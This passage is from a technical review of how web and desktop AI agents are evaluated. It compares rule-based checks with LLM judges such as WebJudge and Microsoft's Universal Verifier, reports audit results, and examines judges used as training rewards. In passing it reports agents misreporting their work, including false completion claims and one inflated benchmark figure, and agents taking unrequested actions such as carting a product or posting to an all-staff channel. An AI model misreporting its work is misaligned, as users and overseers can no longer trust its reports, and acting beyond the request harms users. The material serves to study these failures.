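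Chow and colleagues therefore combined the two benchmarks. They used the revised instructions from WebArena Verified but went back to checking the agent's answer or the state of the site, correcting reference answers where necessary. For navigation tasks, they asked the agent to return information that appears only on the target page. This works whether or not the agent uses a browser, but someone had to find suitable information for each of these tasks.

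They also discarded 42 of the 623 single-site tasks (nearly 7%) because they found the instructions too vague or the task impossible for even a fully capable browser agent to complete reliably. ServiceNow had already audited the benchmark by hand, so one round of repair evidently didn't settle every case, though some of these judgments may be matters of opinion.

### Two audits from 2026

Newer agents might have learned to answer in the forms that WebArena's original rules accept, in which case those rules would miss fewer successes. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested the rules on GPT-5.5. The model attempted all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, under four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. It kept a structured memory of its progress in every setting.

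Human reviewers then checked every run that the rules had marked as a failure. They changed a verdict only when the site, the screenshots or the answer showed that the agent had done what was asked. The agent's claim to have finished didn't count. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers kept the failure verdict.

| Setting | Passed by the rules | Successful after review |
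|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers found 47 missed successes in all, or 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points per setting. The common causes were strict formatting, changes to a site that the rule overlooked, and valid results followed by a stop command in the wrong form.

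These errors also affect comparisons between settings. According to the rule-based checks, the agent without guidance had six fewer successes when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps. After review, the difference was only one. Each task was run only once, so neither difference is good evidence about step limits, but a developer who relied on the rules might have concluded that extra steps did harm.

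The rules passed 192 runs across the four settings. If all those passes were right, the rules' recall was 80%. If one in six was wrong, as in AgentRewardBench, recall was about 77%. Both figures are well above AgentRewardBench's 55.9%, but they come from different tasks and a different agent, and Gan and colleagues' strict standard of evidence may have excluded some successes. The old rules still miss many successes, though perhaps fewer than they did in 2025.

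In July, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined a broader sample of 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. Of these, 93 came from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

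Of the 150 failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had done the task in 10.7% of the runs, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. The rates differed between benchmarks much as AgentRewardBench would predict. On WebArena, 5 of the 23 runs marked as failures (22%) were successes. GPT-4o's scores in AgentRewardBench imply that at least 22% of its rule-based failures on WebArena were successes too. The close match is partly luck, since 5 out of 23 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%. On WorkArena, Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs.

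The reviewers often disagreed about the difficult runs. On the 104 runs that people labelled, one group judged 20.2% of the failure verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. Removing the screenshots also reduced the number of missed successes the models found, from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

Both audits covered only runs that the rules had marked as failures, so neither gives a newer estimate of how often the rules mark an unsuccessful run as a success. They also tested the original rules, not the repaired ones in WebArena Verified.

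Better matching wouldn't have helped with the broken tasks. Five of the 23 AssistantBench runs failed because a search engine was down or the agent was blocked by a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The rules correctly marked these runs as failures, but such failures are weak evidence of how well the agents can search.

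## Better judges and their use in training, 2025 to 2026

WebArena Verified does not use LLM judges, so it avoids their faults, but this approach works only for tasks that a program can score. Other researchers tried to build better judges that look at more than the last page of a run.

### WebJudge

Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley released WebJudge in April 2025, the same month as AgentRewardBench. It works in three steps:

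1. A language model reads the task and lists its key requirements, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only those that reach a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

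WebJudge ignores the agent's reasoning and its closing reply, because these replies often describe things that never happened. It costs more to run than earlier judges because it calls a model for every screenshot, and some agents produce more than 100 in a run.

*An Illusion of Progress?* compared WebJudge with human verdicts on six agents, each of which attempted 300 tasks on live websites. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. AER agreed on 79.5%, and the judge from WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark, on 78.7%. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's reply but not the actions.

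On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% precision, compared with 69.8% for the best of the original 12 judges. WebJudge reached 73.7% when it used the same version of GPT-4o as that judge. About 4 of the 12 percentage points of improvement therefore come from the new procedure, and the rest from the change of model.

The o4-mini version also rejected many successful runs. It estimated the four agents' average success rate on WebArena at about 27%, compared with the experts' 38%. Its precision there was 81.2%, so by the inflation formula its recall was about 27 × 0.812 ÷ 38, or 58%, close to the 55.9% recall of the benchmarks' own rules.

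### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes how the Universal Verifier, introduced by Microsoft Research in April 2026, works. Microsoft Research developed it with a co-author at Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents.

The verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, from the task alone. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single step, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. A model can also invent requirements, even without seeing the run. For a task that involved searching for a concert and the performers' songs, one earlier rubric required ticket information and web links that the user never requested. The instructions now forbid adding such requirements.

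Each criterion must also be independent of the others. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the wrong name, but not for the net worth, because it had looked up Timberlake's correctly.

Next, the verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. WebJudge selects screenshots once for the whole task, so it can drop the only one with evidence about a particular requirement. The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores can expose false claims by the agent. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

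A separate pass looks for side effects, which a rubric can't list in advance. For example, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the cart.

The verifier's final output is a process score and an outcome judgment. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent carried out the steps it could control. The outcome judgment is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Scoring the two separately would help with the AssistantBench runs that a CAPTCHA stopped.

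All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65, while AgentRewardBench's simplified judge needs one.

### Agreement with people

The Microsoft team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement no better than chance gives 0, so a judge that fails every run gets a kappa of 0, however high its accuracy.

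In one of the team's two test sets, the verifier agreed with people on 88% of runs. The published error rates imply that people marked about 16% of the runs successful and the verifier about 18%. Two raters assigning verdicts at random at those rates would agree on 72% of runs (0.16 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.57, which matches the reported 0.58 apart from rounding.

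The test sets, together called CUAVerifierBench, contain 246 runs by one small Microsoft agent, Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them (the internal set), and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table gives results for the outcome verdict. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that a judge marks as successful, and "missed" is the share of successful runs that it marks as failed.

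| Judge and model | Internal κ | FPR | Missed | Browserbase κ | FPR | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

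The Universal Verifier almost never judged a failed run successful on the internal set, but it missed nearly a third of the successful runs on both sets.

To test whether the new judge's lead came from its newer model, the team ran the two older judges with GPT-5.2. Both became stricter, passing fewer failures but missing more successes. The paper calls the overall improvement modest. That is fair for WebJudge, whose kappa fell on the internal set, but GPT-5.2 closed about half of the gap for WebVoyager's judge on the Browserbase set, so the model matters too.

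The same team built the verifier and its test, which probably inflates the result. The verifier's lead designer revised it over 32 experiments, guided by its agreement with the internal labels, so the 0.64 comes from data that shaped the design. The Browserbase set is a fairer test, though its annotators saw the verifier's unscored rubric before deciding.

The annotators also agreed with the verifier less before they saw its verdicts, with a kappa of 0.39 in that blind stage and 0.63 after they read its reasoning. Of the 34 outcome verdicts they changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some changes were clearly right. One annotator had approved the choice of a used Porsche, then saw that the page showed a cheaper one. But a confident explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, so the blind figure is better evidence of independent agreement. The kappa between two annotators' blind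 verdicts was 0.57.

### Converting precision into a false positive rate

About 30% of the runs that AgentRewardBench's best judge passed were failures. WebJudge's false positive rate on Microsoft's internal set was 22%, meaning that it passed 22% of the runs that had failed. The two percentages are shares of different groups of runs, so the lower one doesn't mean that WebJudge did better.

The conversion depends on how often agents succeed. The experts' success rates in Lù and colleagues' AgentRewardBench results average about 27% across the agents on WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. At that rate, 1,000 attempts include 270 successes and 730 failures. The GPT-4o judge, with a recall of 83.1%, passes 224 of the successes. These make up 69.8% of everything it passes, so it passes 321 runs in total, of which 97 are failures. Its false positive rate is 97 ÷ 730, or about 13%. With a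 true success rate of 25%, it would be 12%. In general, if *s* is the true success rate,

false positive rate = s ÷ (1 − s) × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

The 2025 judge had a lower false positive rate on its own benchmark than WebJudge had on Microsoft's. The agents, tasks and annotators were all different, so the lower rate doesn't mean it is the better judge.

Precision can be just as misleading, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. About 57% of the internal runs succeeded, so WebJudge's precision there was about 80% despite its 22% false positive rate. On the Browserbase set, where only about 16% of runs succeeded, the Universal Verifier's precision works out at about 61%, although its false positive rate was only 8%. A developer choosing a judge needs to know its recall and false positive rate, and roughly how often the agent succeeds.

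### Newer models on the old benchmark

In November 2026, Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested newer models on 292 AgentRewardBench runs from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena. The experts had marked 92 of these runs successful, so the false positive rates below follow from precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2% |
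| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3% |

All four judges exceed 70% precision, which no judge reached in 2025. Their recall is lower than their precision, so they underestimate agents' success, much as the rules do, whereas the 2025 judges overestimated it. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the measured success rate would be only 61% of the true rate.

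These figures aren't a clean measure of progress. The sample has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, and the judges received only text, even for VisualWebArena's image tasks. That text included at most 12,000 characters of the final page. A judge may reasonably mark a successful run as failed when its input lacks the evidence of success, so screenshots might have raised recall.

The balance also depends on the cutoff. Each model gave a probability of success, and Subramanian counted 50% or more as a pass. A lower cutoff would pass more successful runs and more failed ones. The chance that a judge rates a random successful run above a random failed one doesn't depend on the cutoff. It was 93% for Opus 5.5 and 87% for Haiku 5.5, so Haiku's very low recall exaggerates how poorly it distinguishes successful runs from failed ones.

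Side effects remained hard to detect. The four models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 27% to 34% for side effects and 84% to 90% for repetition.

Subramanian, the paper's only author, works at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. The paper is mainly about cheaper "decision models" from other companies and uses the four models in the table as a comparison. There is no obvious reason for the paper to favor these four.

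### Longer tasks

Reddy's group returned to judges in October 2026 with *AGENTHORIZON*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks that it built with ServiceNow (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026). People recorded themselves at work on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the tasks had a median of 121 steps.

The annotators wrote instructions in pairs that differed in one important requirement, and recorded both tasks. Swapping the two instructions turns a successful recording into a failure that still looks like finished work. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon and then colors and exports it as requested. When a judge model received the recordings without instructions, it called 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped ones successful. A judge therefore can't do well just by checking whether the work looks finished.

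The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures. On the 528 hardest cases, the best judge was GPT-5.5 working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it could search the record and open screenshots as needed. It accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 80.9%. It again rejected successes more often than it accepted failures.

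Letting a judge use tools to look for its own evidence didn't always help. GPT-5.5 did better with tools than when it received the whole record at once, where it scored 68.6%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, scored 77.6% with the whole record but only 70.4% with tools. Both the surrounding software and the way the judge picks screenshots changed in these comparisons, so it's unclear which caused the difference.

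Lù and colleagues found that side effects were the hardest kind of failure to identify on this benchmark too. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 marked a project-management task as successful even though the recording included an unrequested post to an all-staff channel.

These failures come from people who competently carried out a different instruction. Real agents also get stuck, crash or drift from the task, and some of those failures are probably easier to spot. The team also didn't measure how often independent annotators agreed, so it isn't clear how close to perfect a judge could get.

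### Phones, rankings and rewards

An August 2026 study of phone agents casts some doubt on elaborate judges. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four agents, had two to four people label each one, and tested six judging methods with five models.

The simplest judge Wang and colleagues tested reads the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots. With Gemini 3 Flash, it judged 90.9% of runs correctly, the best result in the study. The judge from AgentRewardBench, adapted for phones, was the most accurate with two of the five models. A method that splits each task into subgoals and checks them one by one, as WebJudge and the Universal Verifier do in their own ways, was among the weakest, with 78% to 84% accuracy. This shows that a more complicated procedure can be less accurate than a simple one, but the study didn't test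 WebJudge or the Universal Verifier, so their designs may still be useful.

The study also examined whether more accurate judges rank agents more as people do. Across 30 combinations of method and model, a judge's balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how closely its ranking matched the human one, while precision alone had a correlation of 0.00. Precision may still be the right priority for choosing training data, but it's a poor guide to which judge will produce a reliable leaderboard.

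Wang and colleagues used judges to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent practices tasks and learns from the verdicts. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent with four sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision-related note | Best success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6% | – | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | – | 45.4% |
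| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | precision 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | precision 80.2% | 39.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards performed better. However, the agent trained on the rule-based check had an unfair advantage, because the final test used the same check and the agent could learn its quirks. Excluding that check leaves three judges, which is too few to establish a general relationship.

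The last two rows are a small test of Lù's argument for putting precision first. The two judges were equally accurate, and the agent trained with the more precise one scored 2.7 points higher when each agent was measured at its best point in training. But on the full set of tasks at the end of training, the two agents tied.

### What Reddy's group did with its own judge

Lù and Reddy used a judge to select training data in Agent-as-Annotators, the system in their April 2026 paper on training small agents. Gemini 3 Pro explored WebArena's six sites as a series of invented users and wrote 3,000 tasks, each with a hint about the expected result, such as "the repository should contain a new file named X". It then attempted each task on a freshly reset site without seeing the hint. Finally, it used the hint to judge whether the run had succeeded.

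The hint gives the judge something like the reference answer in a rule-based check, but the judge can still accept different wording. However, the same model wrote the task, the hint and the verdict, so a misunderstanding of the site could affect all three.

The judge kept 2,322 of the 3,000 runs. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 31.0% on WebArena before training on them and 41.5% after. To see what each part contributed, Lù and Reddy trained other copies on different data:

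| Training data | Runs | WebArena score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.0% |
| All runs, no judge | 2,999 | 37.0% |
| Runs the judge kept | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| Smaller set the judge kept | 715 | 37.0% |
| Small set, with hints | 600 | 37.8% |
| Small set, without hints | 600 | 35.4% |

Filtering the training runs with the judge added 4.5 points, and 715 filtered runs worked as well as 2,999 unfiltered ones. Hints added 2.4 points. With 381 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gain from filtering suggests that the judge helps but doesn't establish it, and the gain from hints could easily be due to chance.

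The training gain is weak evidence of how often the judge was right. Training on unfiltered runs, without any judge, produced 6.0 of the 10.5 points. The other 4.5 points suggest that the runs the judge kept were better examples on average than those it discarded, but a judge could achieve that just by removing runs in which the agent wandered or gave up. Lù and Reddy acknowledge that they never measured the judge's false positive rate against human labels.

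The judge may not have needed to be very accurate. If Gemini really succeeded on 75% of the tasks, a judge with the GPT-4o judge's recall of 83.1% and false positive rate of 13% would have a precision of about 95%, because there were few failures to mistake for successes. The same judge would do much worse at filtering the runs of a weak agent learning from its own attempts.

The trained model's gain on WebArena probably doesn't come merely from learning to phrase answers in a form the benchmark's rules accept, because its score also rose from 33.3% to 51.5% on WorkArena's single tasks. Those tasks were absent from its training data, and their database checks agreed closely with the experts in AgentRewardBench.
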